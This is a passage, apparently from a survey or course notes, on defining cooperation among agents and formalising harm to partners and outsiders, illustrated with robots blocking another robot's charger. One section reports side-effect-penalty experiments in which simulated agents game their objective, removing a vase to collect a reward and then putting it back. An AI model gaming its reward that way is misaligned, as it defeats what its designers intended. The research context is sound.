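Salomone-Sehr also argues that a shared intention doesn't guarantee cooperation. Bratman had already given the example of Japanese troops and British prisoners of war who share an intention to build a bridge over the River Kwai, although the troops coerce the prisoners into taking part.

An activity can be cooperative under one description and not under another. A game of chess is cooperative when described as "our playing by the rules", but not when described as "the game that ended in your humiliating defeat". So a defender could answer the bridge example by saying that the work is cooperative under the description that the troops and the prisoners share, such as "our building the bridge".

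Salomone-Sehr therefore looks for a shared intention whose content is itself uncooperative. Azealia and Bryn play for the same soccer team. They can score by sharing the effort and applause equally, or one can outshine the other by doing more and taking most of the praise. These options are equally likely to produce a goal. But if each tries to outshine the other, they won't score, which is the outcome both like least.

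Bryn takes advantage of Azealia's restraint and outshines her. Azealia knows she is so competitive that she will spoil the move unless she keeps in mind that Bryn is going to outshine her. She therefore intends that they score by Bryn outshining her, and Bryn intends the same. They share an intention, but what they intend is that one of them takes advantage of the other.

The defender can reply that Azealia and Bryn also share an intention simply to score together. Salomone-Sehr calls this a Pyrrhic victory, since the dispute is then mostly about words. In another version of his example, Bryn threatens Azealia before the match until she agrees to be the one in the shadow. Their scoring then isn't cooperative under any description, in the sense of "cooperative" that excludes coercion.

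The version with threats is the better counterexample. Without them, it isn't obvious that Bryn exploits Azealia, because teammates often accept an unequal share of the glory to score. We would need to know whether Azealia had a fair chance to object.

### The coordination and agency conditions

Salomone-Sehr concludes that a group of agents cooperates if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **The coordination condition:** the agents' activities interlock in the service of a common purpose, or a common set of purposes.
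- **The agency condition:** no participant undermines another participant's agency, or tries to, as part of carrying out the activity.

Activities interlock when they depend on each other in a relevant way. Two people who separately pick up plastic bottles on the same beach both want it clean, but they don't meet the coordination condition if neither's work depends on the other's. Two boxers in a clinch don't meet it either, because each adjusts every move to the other's in order to frustrate him, and their entangled arms are a by-product of conflicting aims. The same boxers may cooperate in holding a match by the rules, so anyone judging whether they cooperate has to specify the activity.

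The participants don't have to adopt the common purpose. On the assembly line it comes from the supervisor, whose instructions are steps in a single project, and at the gym it comes from the roles of teacher and pupil. Participants don't need common knowledge either. Salomone-Sehr borrows an example from Ludwig in which operators at separate sites follow a procedure for launching nuclear missiles after an attack on their country. The procedure requires all of them, but they can't communicate and each has reason to doubt that the others survived. If they have survived and follow the procedure, they are coordinated, although none of them knows it.

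The agency condition excludes coercion, which bypasses a partner's agency, and exploitation, which hijacks it. An arrangement can fail this condition even if it benefits everyone. Exploited workers may be better off than the unemployed, but Salomone-Sehr doesn't count their work for the exploiter as cooperation. Someone can also exploit others without wanting to, as when a business owner can't survive without paying starvation wages.

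Pressure doesn't always undermine agency. Suppose two people robbing a jeweller's shop have agreed to take the diamonds, but one is tempted to waste time on some gold chains. If the other coerces him into keeping to the plan, this may help him do what he had decided to do. People disagree about what counts as exploitation, and Salomone-Sehr accepts that they will therefore disagree about what counts as cooperation.

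The most important disagreement is about whether people can cooperate under threat. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, says that only "brute" coercion rules out intentional cooperation. Coercion is brute when the coercer means to bypass the other person's intentions or doesn't care whether he does. His example is a cook who handcuffs someone to a broken oven door so that the captive's body keeps it closed. A threat changes a person's incentives, but he still forms the intention himself. Blomberg compares this to Odysseus asking Circe to threaten to burn down his home if he gave in to the Sirens. If the threat had kept him on course, he would still have sailed past them through his own agency.

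On this view, the prisoners at the River Kwai could cooperate with troops who merely threatened them. But the prisoners didn't ask to be threatened, whereas Odysseus would have arranged the threat himself. Salomone-Sehr's stricter usage is also more helpful to someone who has to judge a joint task, because a partner's good work under threat is weak evidence of what it would do without the threat. The agency condition would forbid robot A to threaten robot B or to trick it into lifting by falsely telling it that its parcels had been cancelled.

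### Whether the conditions are too weak

Commuters in a crowded subway station adjust their speed and direction to each other. Salomone-Sehr accepts that they cooperate, provided they also meet the agency condition, though a critic might say that the coordination condition is too broad if it includes them. The commuters avoid collisions and so share a crowded space, and transport staff might thank them for their cooperation. They can do this without sharing an intention, for example if those who stand on the escalator keep right and those who walk keep left.

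The staff's thanks are weak evidence of cooperation, since staff say the same to people who merely obey an order. But the reply is consistent with Bratman's remark about strangers on a sidewalk. Bratman denies that the strangers are walking together, while Salomone-Sehr claims only that the commuters share the space cooperatively.

In a case from *Joint Action* that further challenges the account, two agents lift a heavy block by pulling on opposite ends of a rope that runs through a system of pulleys. The rope links the forces of the two pulls, so the pulls are coordinated even if nothing in the agents' minds coordinates them. If a wall hides the agents from each other and each thinks it is lifting the block alone, they still seem to meet both of Salomone-Sehr's conditions. He could accept that this is cooperation too, because he suggests that people who mindlessly follow footprint stickers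 in a subway tunnel may cooperate without knowing it. His conditions then describe a very minimal kind of cooperation, and anyone who needs agents to keep working together when the rope breaks would have to add further conditions.

Salomone-Sehr also argues that cooperation doesn't require a willingness to help, which is Bratman's third mark. In his counterexample, rivals in a singing competition have to sing duets, but the judges score each singer individually on the ability to keep in unison. The singers don't want to go out of their way to help each other, and arguably have no reason to, but they cooperate while they sing. He grants that willingness to help is often desirable, and that there is also a concept of full cooperation that requires it.

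The example is imperfect, because a singer whose score depends on unison has some reason to follow a rival who drifts off pitch. Even so, the example makes it plausible that partners can cooperate without a general commitment to support each other. Bratman's marks describe something closer to full cooperation, while Salomone-Sehr's conditions give the minimum.

The lecture notes treat cooperation as a matter of degree. They describe a married couple, both economists, who choose how to do things by considering only their combined burden. After their divorce, each considers only his or her own burden. They still do things together that benefit both, but their actions seem less cooperative. The notes propose that actions are more cooperative the more weight each agent gives to how demanding and how effective everyone's actions are overall. This is useful for comparing partners who already meet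 the minimum. It can't replace the agency condition, since the plan with the smallest combined burden may leave one partner with all the hard work.

### Collective goals

The coordination condition refers to a common purpose, which the agents may not intend. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, explain what gives actions such a purpose without requiring any special mental state. They propose that the actions of several agents have a collective goal when some state, structure or situation coordinates all of them in a way that would normally help bring about a single outcome. It is not enough for each agent to pursue the outcome separately. A shared intention can coordinate the actions, but for ants that farm fungus, scent marks and patterns of behaviour may do so.

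They illustrate the difference with two bear hunts. In one, two hunters from villages on opposite sides of a mountain track the same bear without knowing about each other. Both shoot when it comes into view, and the two wounds together kill it, though neither would have alone. In the other, two friends hide in a tree, wait for the bear together, and kill it with the same combination of shots. All four hunters aim to kill a bear, but only the friends' actions have its death as a collective goal, because nothing coordinates the villagers' actions.

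Butterfill and Sinigaglia offer this as a possible account of acting jointly, but they allow that it may leave out cooperation or commitment. To settle this, they would find out whether the processes that enable cooperation are distinct from those that enable collective goals. The example of the bridge over the River Kwai already gives a reason to distinguish cooperation from collective goals, because the prisoners' and the troops' actions can have the bridge as a collective goal while the troops coerce the prisoners. Collective goals can therefore clarify the coordination condition, but they don't replace the agency condition.

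They are also convenient for judging robots, because an observer can look for whatever coordinates their actions without first deciding whether the robots have intentions.

### People outside the activity

The agency condition protects only participants. If the jewel robbers plan well and don't coerce or exploit each other, they meet both conditions even though they are robbing the jeweller. If they force the jeweller at gunpoint to open the safe, his action also serves their purpose, so whether the joint action is cooperative depends on whom we count as a participant. The robbers cooperate with each other but not with the jeweller.

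Robots A and B can likewise cooperate in taking the cabinet by the short route past C's charger, whether or not this harms C.

### A checklist

Someone who has to judge a joint action can ask:

1. Which activity is in question, and who takes part in it?
2. Do the participants' actions interlock in the service of a common purpose?
3. Does any participant undermine another's agency, or try to, for instance by coercion, deception or exploitation?
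4. Would the participants help each other if necessary?

If the answer to question 2 is yes and to question 3 is no, the participants cooperate at least minimally. If the answer to question 4 is also yes, they are closer to full cooperation. The table gives the verdicts on Salomone-Sehr's two conditions and shows that these verdicts depend little on whether the participants share an intention.

| Activity | Interlocking actions with a common purpose? | Participants' agency intact? | Cooperative? | Shared intention? |
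|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees work in a large firm | Yes | Yes, unless the firm exploits them | Yes, if it doesn't | Not necessarily |
| Dominique instructs Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Troops and prisoners build the bridge | Yes | No | No, though Blomberg would allow it if the troops only made threats | Possibly |
| Azealia and Bryn score | Yes | No, if Bryn exploits or threatens Azealia | No, if she does | Yes |
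| Boxers hold each other in a clinch | No | Yes | No | No |
| Commuters avoid collisions | Yes | Yes, if nobody shoves | Yes, minimally | Not necessarily |
| Villagers shoot the same bear | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rivals sing a duet | Yes | Yes | Yes, even without a commitment to help | Probably |
| A gang robs a jeweller | Yes | Yes, among the robbers | Yes, among the robbers | Yes |
| A and B take the short route | Yes | Yes | Yes, at C's expense | Depends on the account |

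## Defining harm to partners and outsiders

The agency condition doesn't stop A and B from taking the short route, which cuts C's earnings from 4 to 1, so a designer might add the instruction "do no harm". But a robot can't follow this instruction until the designer has decided three things:

1. whose losses count,
2. which baseline to use, and
3. whether consent or compensation cancels a harm.

Some answers allow the short route and others forbid it.

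### Whose losses count

The narrowest answer is to count only the losses of whoever the agent works for. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm to an agent's owner, the party that deploys the agent, gives it access to resources and answers for its actions. A series of actions harms the owner if at least one of them helps to cause a change that leaves the owner worse off than before:

$$U(s') < U(s_0)$$

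Here $s_0$ is the state before the actions, $s'$ is the state after them, and $U$ measures how good a state is for the owner. This definition helps protect people from their own agents. But if A and B checked for nothing else, they would take the short route, because both their owners gain from it.

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, also covers third parties. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how many people it affects.

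To protect partners and outsiders, a designer can apply the formula to each of them, using C's utility, for example, in place of the owner's. A also has to know that C exists. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an agent's expected harm relative to the agent's internal model of the world. If A's model leaves out C, A expects no harm from the short route, however badly C needs its charger. Anyone judging A therefore has to consider both what C lost and what A could have found out.

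### Comparing with the state before the act

A before-and-after comparison is easy to make but can miss a gain that an agent prevents. Suppose C has 0 in its account in the morning, and A and B then move the cabinet, blocking C's charger. C still earns 1 by evening, so it is richer than it was before the move. Under the formula, this counts as harm only if $U$ already includes what C could expect to earn.

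Using the earlier state as a baseline can also make an agent meddle. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained simple simulated agents with a penalty for disturbing their surroundings. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. When the penalty measures departures from the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent the person from eating it, because eating it can't be undone.

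An alternative is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a disturbance. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

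Krakovna and colleagues avoid both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and including delayed effects. But *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that this baseline may discourage agents from acting when safety requires it. For example, if A and B are carrying the cabinet up a ramp, A could let go without a penalty even if the cabinet then rolled over B. These penalties measure disturbance to the surroundings, not harm to someone, but a definition of harm also needs a baseline.

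### Comparing with what would have happened

According to the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They compare the action with a default action, which need not be doing nothing:

$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

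The agent did $a$ in circumstances $x$, and the outcome was $y$. The default action $\bar a$ would have led to some outcome $y^*$, whose probability we estimate from everything that actually happened. The harm is the average loss over these possible outcomes, counting the loss as zero wherever the default would have been no better. If we know what the default would have led to, the harm is the loss for that outcome. For C, it is 4 − 1 = 3 when the default is that A and B carry parcels.

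Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but the researchers point out that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

This is because the formula gives treatment 1 an expected harm of 0 compared with no treatment, since everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Out of 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived. Both have a net gain of 30 lives, so an agent that looks only at survival rates can't tell them apart.

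An agent needs a causal model to use this definition, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, no objective based only on actions and outcomes can replace such a model. For any such objective, the environment could change in a way that makes the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterward.

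*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar comparison and separates how often an action harms people from how much they lose. If C needs the charger on one day in five and loses 3 on those days, the short route has a harm rate of 0.2 and an average loss of 0.6 a day.

### When something else would have caused the loss

Suppose a cleaning machine would have blocked the charger if A and B hadn't. C earns 1 either way, so by the formula above the short route does C no harm. Philosophers call this problem preemption, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a more serious example. A military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The drone surely harmed the refugees, even though they would have died anyway.

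Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility $d$, a level of wellbeing that serves as the baseline. An action $x$ with outcome $o$ harms someone if

- **H1:** $u(o) < d$, so the person ends up below the default, and
- **H2:** there is an alternative action $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ with $u(o) < u(o')$, such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

In testing for causes, we may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. The cleaning machine did not in fact block the charger. If we hold that fixed and take away A and B, C earns 4. A and B therefore caused C to earn 1 rather than 4, and if the default is 4 they harmed C. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm for a given alternative is

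$$\max\bigl(0,\;\min(d,u(o'))-u(o)\bigr)$$

which gives 4 − 1 = 3 here.

Richens and colleagues can get the same result by ignoring the effect that A and B have on the cleaning machine. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who may choose which effects to ignore can tailor the verdict. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which holding facts fixed gives the wrong verdict. A soldier is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't, so the officer can't save him. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so under H1 and H2 the officer harmed him.

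This is a good objection, but the other problem is worse for joint tasks. If ten robots are each ready to block C's charger whenever the rest leave it free, whichever one blocks it does no harm under the simple counterfactual formula. It does harm under the causal definition, although that definition is harder to compute when a model has many variables. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should weigh both the counterfactual impact of an action and whether Claude is the proximate cause.

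The verdict can also depend on which alternatives a designer includes, since leaving one out can make a harm look unavoidable. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures Bob, though less badly than the collision would have. This counts as harm, but they reserve the term "strict harm" for cases where the alternative wouldn't have been worse. The manufacturer says that the only alternative was to do nothing. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear, which would make the harm strict.

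### Harming and failing to help

If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman has only failed to help him. Beckers and colleagues get this result by taking Robin having no clubs as the default, which makes H1 false. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every past season, Robin can expect a set. The default is then higher, and keeping the clubs harms him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

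The same issue arises between partners. Suppose A starts on the cabinet and B stays with its parcels, so A earns 0. If B never agreed to come, it has merely failed to help. If B promised to come, there are two plausible baselines. A would have earned 2 if it had never relied on B, and 5 by the short route if B had kept its promise, so the harm is 2 or 5 depending on the baseline.

Changing the baseline also changes the figures for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They set the default at a cure and compare all the options at once. Treatment 2 now harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, deaths that previously counted only as failures to help. Richens and colleagues answer that this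 compares each patient's treatment with the best one in hindsight, which isn't how doctors normally describe the risks of a medicine.

Neither group gives a general method for choosing the default. Both treat the choice as part of the question, and Beckers and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage. It does let them explain why reasonable people disagree. But a default that follows people's expectations can be abused. If A and B block the charger every day for a year, C will come to expect earnings of 1, and by that standard A and B no longer harm C. The default should therefore be fixed before the task starts and shouldn't depend on habits that A and B have forced on C.

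### Interfering with another agent's plan

An agent can also wrong another without lowering the other's payoff. If A locks C in a storeroom on a day when C has no work, C may lose no money, but A has prevented C from doing what it planned.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, have a principle for such cases. An agent shouldn't adopt a plan if it is rationally bound to believe that the plan conflicts with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other has given informed consent. A plan here consists of reasons and the action that the agent takes them to justify. If the reasons are $R_1$ and $R_2$ and the actions are $D_1$ and $D_2$, two plans are consistent for agent $a$ when

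$$\Diamond_a P(D_1\wedge D_2)\;\vee\;\neg\Box_a P(R_1\wedge R_2)$$

Either $a$ can rationally believe that both actions are possible together, or $a$ can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons can't both apply.

The second possibility explains why some coercion is acceptable. For example, a woman plans to cross the street to a bus stop if no cars are coming. A stranger sees a car that she hasn't noticed and pulls her back. The stranger's plan applies only when a car is coming, and hers only when none is, so the plans don't conflict.

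By contrast, suppose C plans to charge at ten because its battery will be low, and A and B plan to block the charger at ten because the cabinet has to move. Both reasons apply, and the two actions can't happen together. If A and B know this, the principle forbids their plan, regardless of how much C would lose.

Kim and colleagues defend the principle by appealing to consistency. They argue that if my reasons justify interfering with you, the same reasons would justify you in interfering with me, so I would be deciding not to do what I have decided to do. This is the weakest part of their case, because two bidders at an auction can each accept that the other has equally good reasons to outbid him without contradicting himself. A designer can still adopt the principle without accepting this argument.

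The principle is also limited in practice because it covers only conflicts that an agent has to believe will happen. Kim and colleagues allow a driver to brake for a pedestrian even though the car behind may run into the driver, because that crash isn't certain, while failing to brake would certainly kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. By the same reasoning, A and B could take the short route if C would only probably need the charger. Estimating expected loss would account for the probable harm to C. A related problem is the person who throws a bomb into a crowd without knowing whom it will hit. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) addresses this by requiring a plan to be consistent with the plans of all the others taken together.

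The other difficulty is that C's plan to use the charger also interferes with A and B's plan to carry the cabinet past it. The principle protects only ethical plans, but moving a cabinet and charging a battery are both innocent, so rules fixed in advance are still needed to decide who has the better claim to that stretch of corridor.

### Maximising the total or avoiding harm

Suppose a burst pipe closes the long route, which avoids harming C and gives the highest total. A and B can now take the short route, for a total of 11, or give up the joint task, for a total of 8. Maximising the total favours the short route, but a rule against harming C forbids it if harm is measured against a baseline of no joint task.

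Beckers and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a healthy man, Billy, who walks past a hospital where five patients will die without transplants. Killing him for his organs would result in fewer deaths. But if the default is that everyone stays in their present state of health, taking his organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody.

A rule against harming others is also less demanding than a rule to maximise their benefit. In another of their examples, Alice has $30 in cash, and the customary tip on her restaurant bill is $20. The waiter would be best off with all $30, but any tip of $20 or more does him no harm.

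The two approaches can be combined in different ways. Kim and colleagues maximise utility only among the actions that pass their other principles, including respect for autonomy. With the long route closed, A and B would therefore stick to delivering their parcels. Richens and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for harm, so the agent maximises $U-\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is its aversion to harm. If we use the robots' total earnings for $U$, taking the short route scores $11-3\lambda$ and skipping the joint task scores 8, so A and B should give up the cabinet if $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

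An advantage of the penalty is that large benefits can outweigh small harms. An absolute rule against harm would forbid the short route even if C lost only a hundredth of a unit and A and B gained thousands. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues also found that a slightly lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the benefit by only 2%. But any finite penalty allows A and B to sacrifice C if they gain enough. Beckers and colleagues suggest an extra penalty when a policy concentrates harm on one identifiable group, which may consist of a single individual. That would help C, who suffers all the harm from the short route.

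### Consent and compensation

C's owner could agree to let the robots block the charger. According to *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), everyone an action may adversely affect should ideally consent to it. For instance, an agent that shares a group photograph for its user needs the agreement of the other people in the picture. A and B therefore can't consent on C's behalf.

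Kim and colleagues explain how consent removes the conflict between plans. Someone who gives informed consent to a risk of interference makes that possibility a condition of her own plan. C's plan becomes "charge at ten unless A and B are moving the cabinet", which no longer conflicts with theirs. C may still earn 3 less, but consent changes whether A and B wrong C by causing that loss.

Consent can also be implicit, as when a patient goes to a doctor for routine treatment. But *Case Study* (2020), a paper on the ethics of language technology, warns that implicit consent can undermine autonomy when nobody has explicitly informed the person and her reasonable expectations are wrong. C's presence in a shared building might imply consent to a brief delay in the corridor, but hardly to losing three-quarters of its earnings.

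Now suppose that A and B each pay C 1.5:

| What A and B do | A | B | C | Total | C's loss against a baseline of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint task | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Short route, no payment | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Short route, with 3 paid to C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Long route, if open | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

The payment doesn't change the total, but it leaves nobody worse off than with no joint task. If C accepts it in advance, A and B can take the short route without breaking a rule against harm, provided that the rule compares final payoffs. The amount is also open to bargaining, because A and B gain 6 between them from the short route and could pay C anything from 3 to 6 without ending up worse off than with their parcels.

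If A and B block the charger without asking and pay C afterwards, they make up the loss but still violate the autonomy principle, because C never agreed to the change of plan. It also matters who pays. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals money from Bob, after which a sympathetic colleague gives Bob the same amount, and argue that the colleague's kindness shouldn't cancel the harm the thief did, even though Bob's final balance is unchanged. Similarly, if the building's owner gave C the 3, A and B would still have harmed C.

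A duty to compensate C for its loss also changes which route A and B prefer when both are open. The short route then leaves each of them with 3.5 instead of 5, so they do better to take the long one.

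## Setting rules that prevent harm

A duty to compensate C gives A and B a reason to take the long route, but it doesn't settle who has the better claim to the corridor outside the charger. A designer can settle this before the robots start work by forbidding certain actions. Looser rules leave the decision to the robots and specify how they should take C's losses into account. These rules are usually less of a burden on A and B, but they depend more on what the robots know about C and on how much weight their owners give C's losses.

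### Social laws

A social law is a rule, set in advance, that bars agents from certain actions so that they don't get in one another's way. For example, if all the robots in a building keep to the right, they never meet head-on.

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) presents social laws as a compromise between two extremes. At one extreme, a single programmer plans what every robot does. That wouldn't have suited a Stanford project described in the paper, which aimed to fill a building with about 100 robots and let members of the department program them individually. At the other extreme, robots negotiate whenever they are about to collide, and they may end up negotiating at every step.

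Shoham and Tennenholtz study how much a law slows robots down using an $n \times n$ grid, like the aisles of a warehouse. Each robot receives destinations at random times, and two robots collide if they occupy the same point. Moving to a neighbouring point normally takes one unit of time.

If the robots can't sense each other, a safe law makes them all follow one closed path through every point. They keep moving at the same speed, so they never collide. But a robot whose destination is one point back has to travel round the whole path, which takes nearly 10,000 moves on a 100 by 100 grid.

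A better law is possible if each robot can sense others one point away. The law turns some of the rows and columns into a coarser grid of one-way streets. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and every robot follows a prescribed circuit inside the blocks. The robots don't collide as long as the grid is large compared with their number. A trip that would take a lone robot $t$ units of time takes at most about $t+2n$, so a trip of length $n$ can take about three times as long.

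Most of this delay comes from waiting, which the law requires because a robot uses extra time and energy to start again after a stop. If the first move after a stop takes 1.5 units instead of 1, the designer can drop the long waits, and trips take only about 1.5 times as long as they would for a robot on its own. Shoham and Tennenholtz conclude that robots that can accelerate with little extra time and energy may be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

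In our example, a law could forbid cabinets on the short route. This keeps the charger free without any negotiation, but A and B each lose 1 per trip, even on days when C doesn't need to charge.

### Finding a useful law

A more precise law would forbid the short route only when C needs its charger. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal model, a social law is a set of constraints $(a,\varphi)$, each forbidding action $a$ in every state where condition $\varphi$ is true. Here $a$ could be "push the cabinet past the charger" and $\varphi$ could be "C's battery is low". A and B can obey this law only if they can find out how much charge C has.

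The definition of a useful law has to include the agents' goals, because a law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision but also stop agents from getting where they need to go. The designer picks a set $F$ of focal states, the states that an agent may need to reach or start from. A law is useful if, for any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in $F$, an agent in $s_1$ has a legal plan that is certain to reach $s_2$, whatever legal actions the other agents take. Stricter laws make the other agents more predictable but leave each agent fewer plans to choose from.

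Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and the search may become hopeless as the number of states grows. They also identify easier cases. One is when an agent's state splits into a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component. In another, few transitions lead out of each state, and the following all hold:

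- The number of focal states is fixed.
- Between any two focal states there is a plan that always passes through the same states.
- Between any two focal states there is a plan with few steps.

If any of these three conditions fails, the problem becomes NP-complete again.

This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the designer has to find a law only once, and people can often see without simulating anyone's route that a law such as keeping right will work. A bigger problem is that the law may no longer fit when different agents arrive. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open both this problem and what happens if some agents disobey.

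### Giving agents a reason to obey

If every other robot gives way at junctions, a robot that never does will get everywhere sooner. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, therefore object that social laws depend on designers who have full control over the agents. An agent that works for its own owner needs a reason to obey. Zlotkin and Rosenschein look for stable rules, which no agent gains by breaking. They consider stability especially important in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with their own goals and strategies.

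Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, adds this requirement to social laws for encounters between two agents. He assumes that each agent is cautious and judges a strategy by the worst payoff it could bring. Let $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ be the strategies that the law permits to the first and second agent, and let $U_1$ be the first agent's payoff. The first agent has no reason to use a forbidden strategy $s'$ if

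$$\min_{t\in\bar T}U_1(s',t)\;\le\;\max_{s\in\bar S}\,\min_{t\in\bar T}U_1(s,t)$$

As long as the second agent obeys the law, the first must not be able to guarantee itself a higher payoff by breaking the law than by obeying it. The same must hold with the roles reversed. For full stability, Tennenholtz also requires that all the strategies the law allows an agent guarantee that agent the same payoff.

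A law that leaves agents some choice can be more stable than a convention, which prescribes exactly what each agent does. Suppose agent B works at one of two loading docks and agent A could profit by taking parcels from the other. If a convention always sends B to the first dock, A knows that the second is unguarded. If a law lets B choose its dock each day, A can't be sure which dock is unguarded, and a cautious A will take only its own parcels. Tennenholtz shows that wherever a stable convention exists, a stable law does too, and that some encounters have a stable law but no stable convention. Some encounters have neither, and finding a stable law is again computationally hard in general.

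This answers Zlotkin and Rosenschein, but it relies on cautious agents. If A thinks B will probably be at the first dock, A may decide the second is worth the risk.

This kind of stability also does little to protect outsiders. Suppose the law tells A and B to use the long route. A can't gain by breaking it alone, since B won't carry the other end past the charger, so the law passes Tennenholtz's test. But if A and B break it together, they each earn 5 instead of 4. To stop this, someone else has to notice and take more than 1 from each, for example by making them compensate C.

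### Do not disturb, and restore

A social law applies to every agent's actions, but an agent can also check its own plans for harm before it acts. Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed this in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* for planners, which are programs that look for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm.

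A planner that considers only its own goal can easily harm someone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a married couple who share a car and both have to get to work. Taking the car is the best plan for either of them alone, but it leaves the other without a ride. They do better with a joint plan in which the husband drives his wife to work and then goes on to his own job.

Weld and Etzioni let a designer give the planner two kinds of condition:

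- **Do not disturb:** the agent must not make the condition false. This takes priority over the agent's goals, so if every plan would violate it, the agent gives up the goal.
- **Restore:** the agent may make the condition false while it works but should make it true again afterwards. This doesn't take priority over the goals, so an agent that can't clean up may still go ahead.

If "C's charger is free" must stay true throughout the task, A and B can't use the short route even when a burst pipe has closed the long one. If it only has to be true again at the end, they can take the cabinet past the charger as long as they don't leave it there. But C still loses whatever it would have earned while the charger was blocked, so restoring a condition is a poor substitute for maintaining it when the harm happens during the work. Restoring works better for things like doors and borrowed tools.

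Before giving up on a plan that threatens a condition, the planner can look for another way to reach the goal or add steps that remove the threat. For instance, A and B might first run a cable from the charger to a place C can still reach. Weld and Etzioni's method can detect potential harm in polynomial time, so the check remains practical as problems get larger.

Cleaning up can also help agents agree. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider two agents that place unlimited worth on their goals, which makes it hard to say how to divide the work fairly. They solve this by including "tidiness", or cleaning up after oneself, in their measure of an agent's utility. They show that two tidy agents can reach an agreement whenever both their goals can be achieved together.

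The main weakness of such conditions is that someone has to write them down. If nobody has told A about the charger, A's plan can pass every check and still block the charger. The conditions also cover only the first half of Asimov's law. They stop A from causing a loss but don't require it to warn C about a fire. Weld and Etzioni also deal only partly with when an agent should prevent people from harming themselves.

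### Penalties for reducing others' prospects

Researchers later tried to get agents to learn what to avoid. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposes adding concern for other agents to general penalties for disturbance, such as those that Krakovna and colleagues tested. The learning agent assumes that others would value certain kinds of reward that it receives itself. A robot that does badly when its own battery is empty would learn not to keep C from charging. This fails when the other agent wants something different, and the paper acknowledges that it has to assume the learning agent's rewards carry over to others.

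In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have a learning agent consider the future welfare and continued agency of everyone its actions may affect. Earlier work considered only how an action changed the agent's own future abilities. By that standard, A could freely block C's charger as long as A never needed it.

Counting future prospects covers some harms that comparing today's earnings misses, such as locking C in a storeroom on a day when it has no work. The designer can also give individuals or groups different weights, so that a hospital robot might count for more than a vending machine. However, the method needs a good estimate of each one's future goals, and an agent can't learn to protect anyone left out of its training.

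Penalizing harm has also partly worked with language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) reports that the share of harmful favours fell by nearly half when agents were penalized for favours that harmed an absent team, although the agents also did somewhat fewer favours.

### Weighing another's benefit against one's own cost

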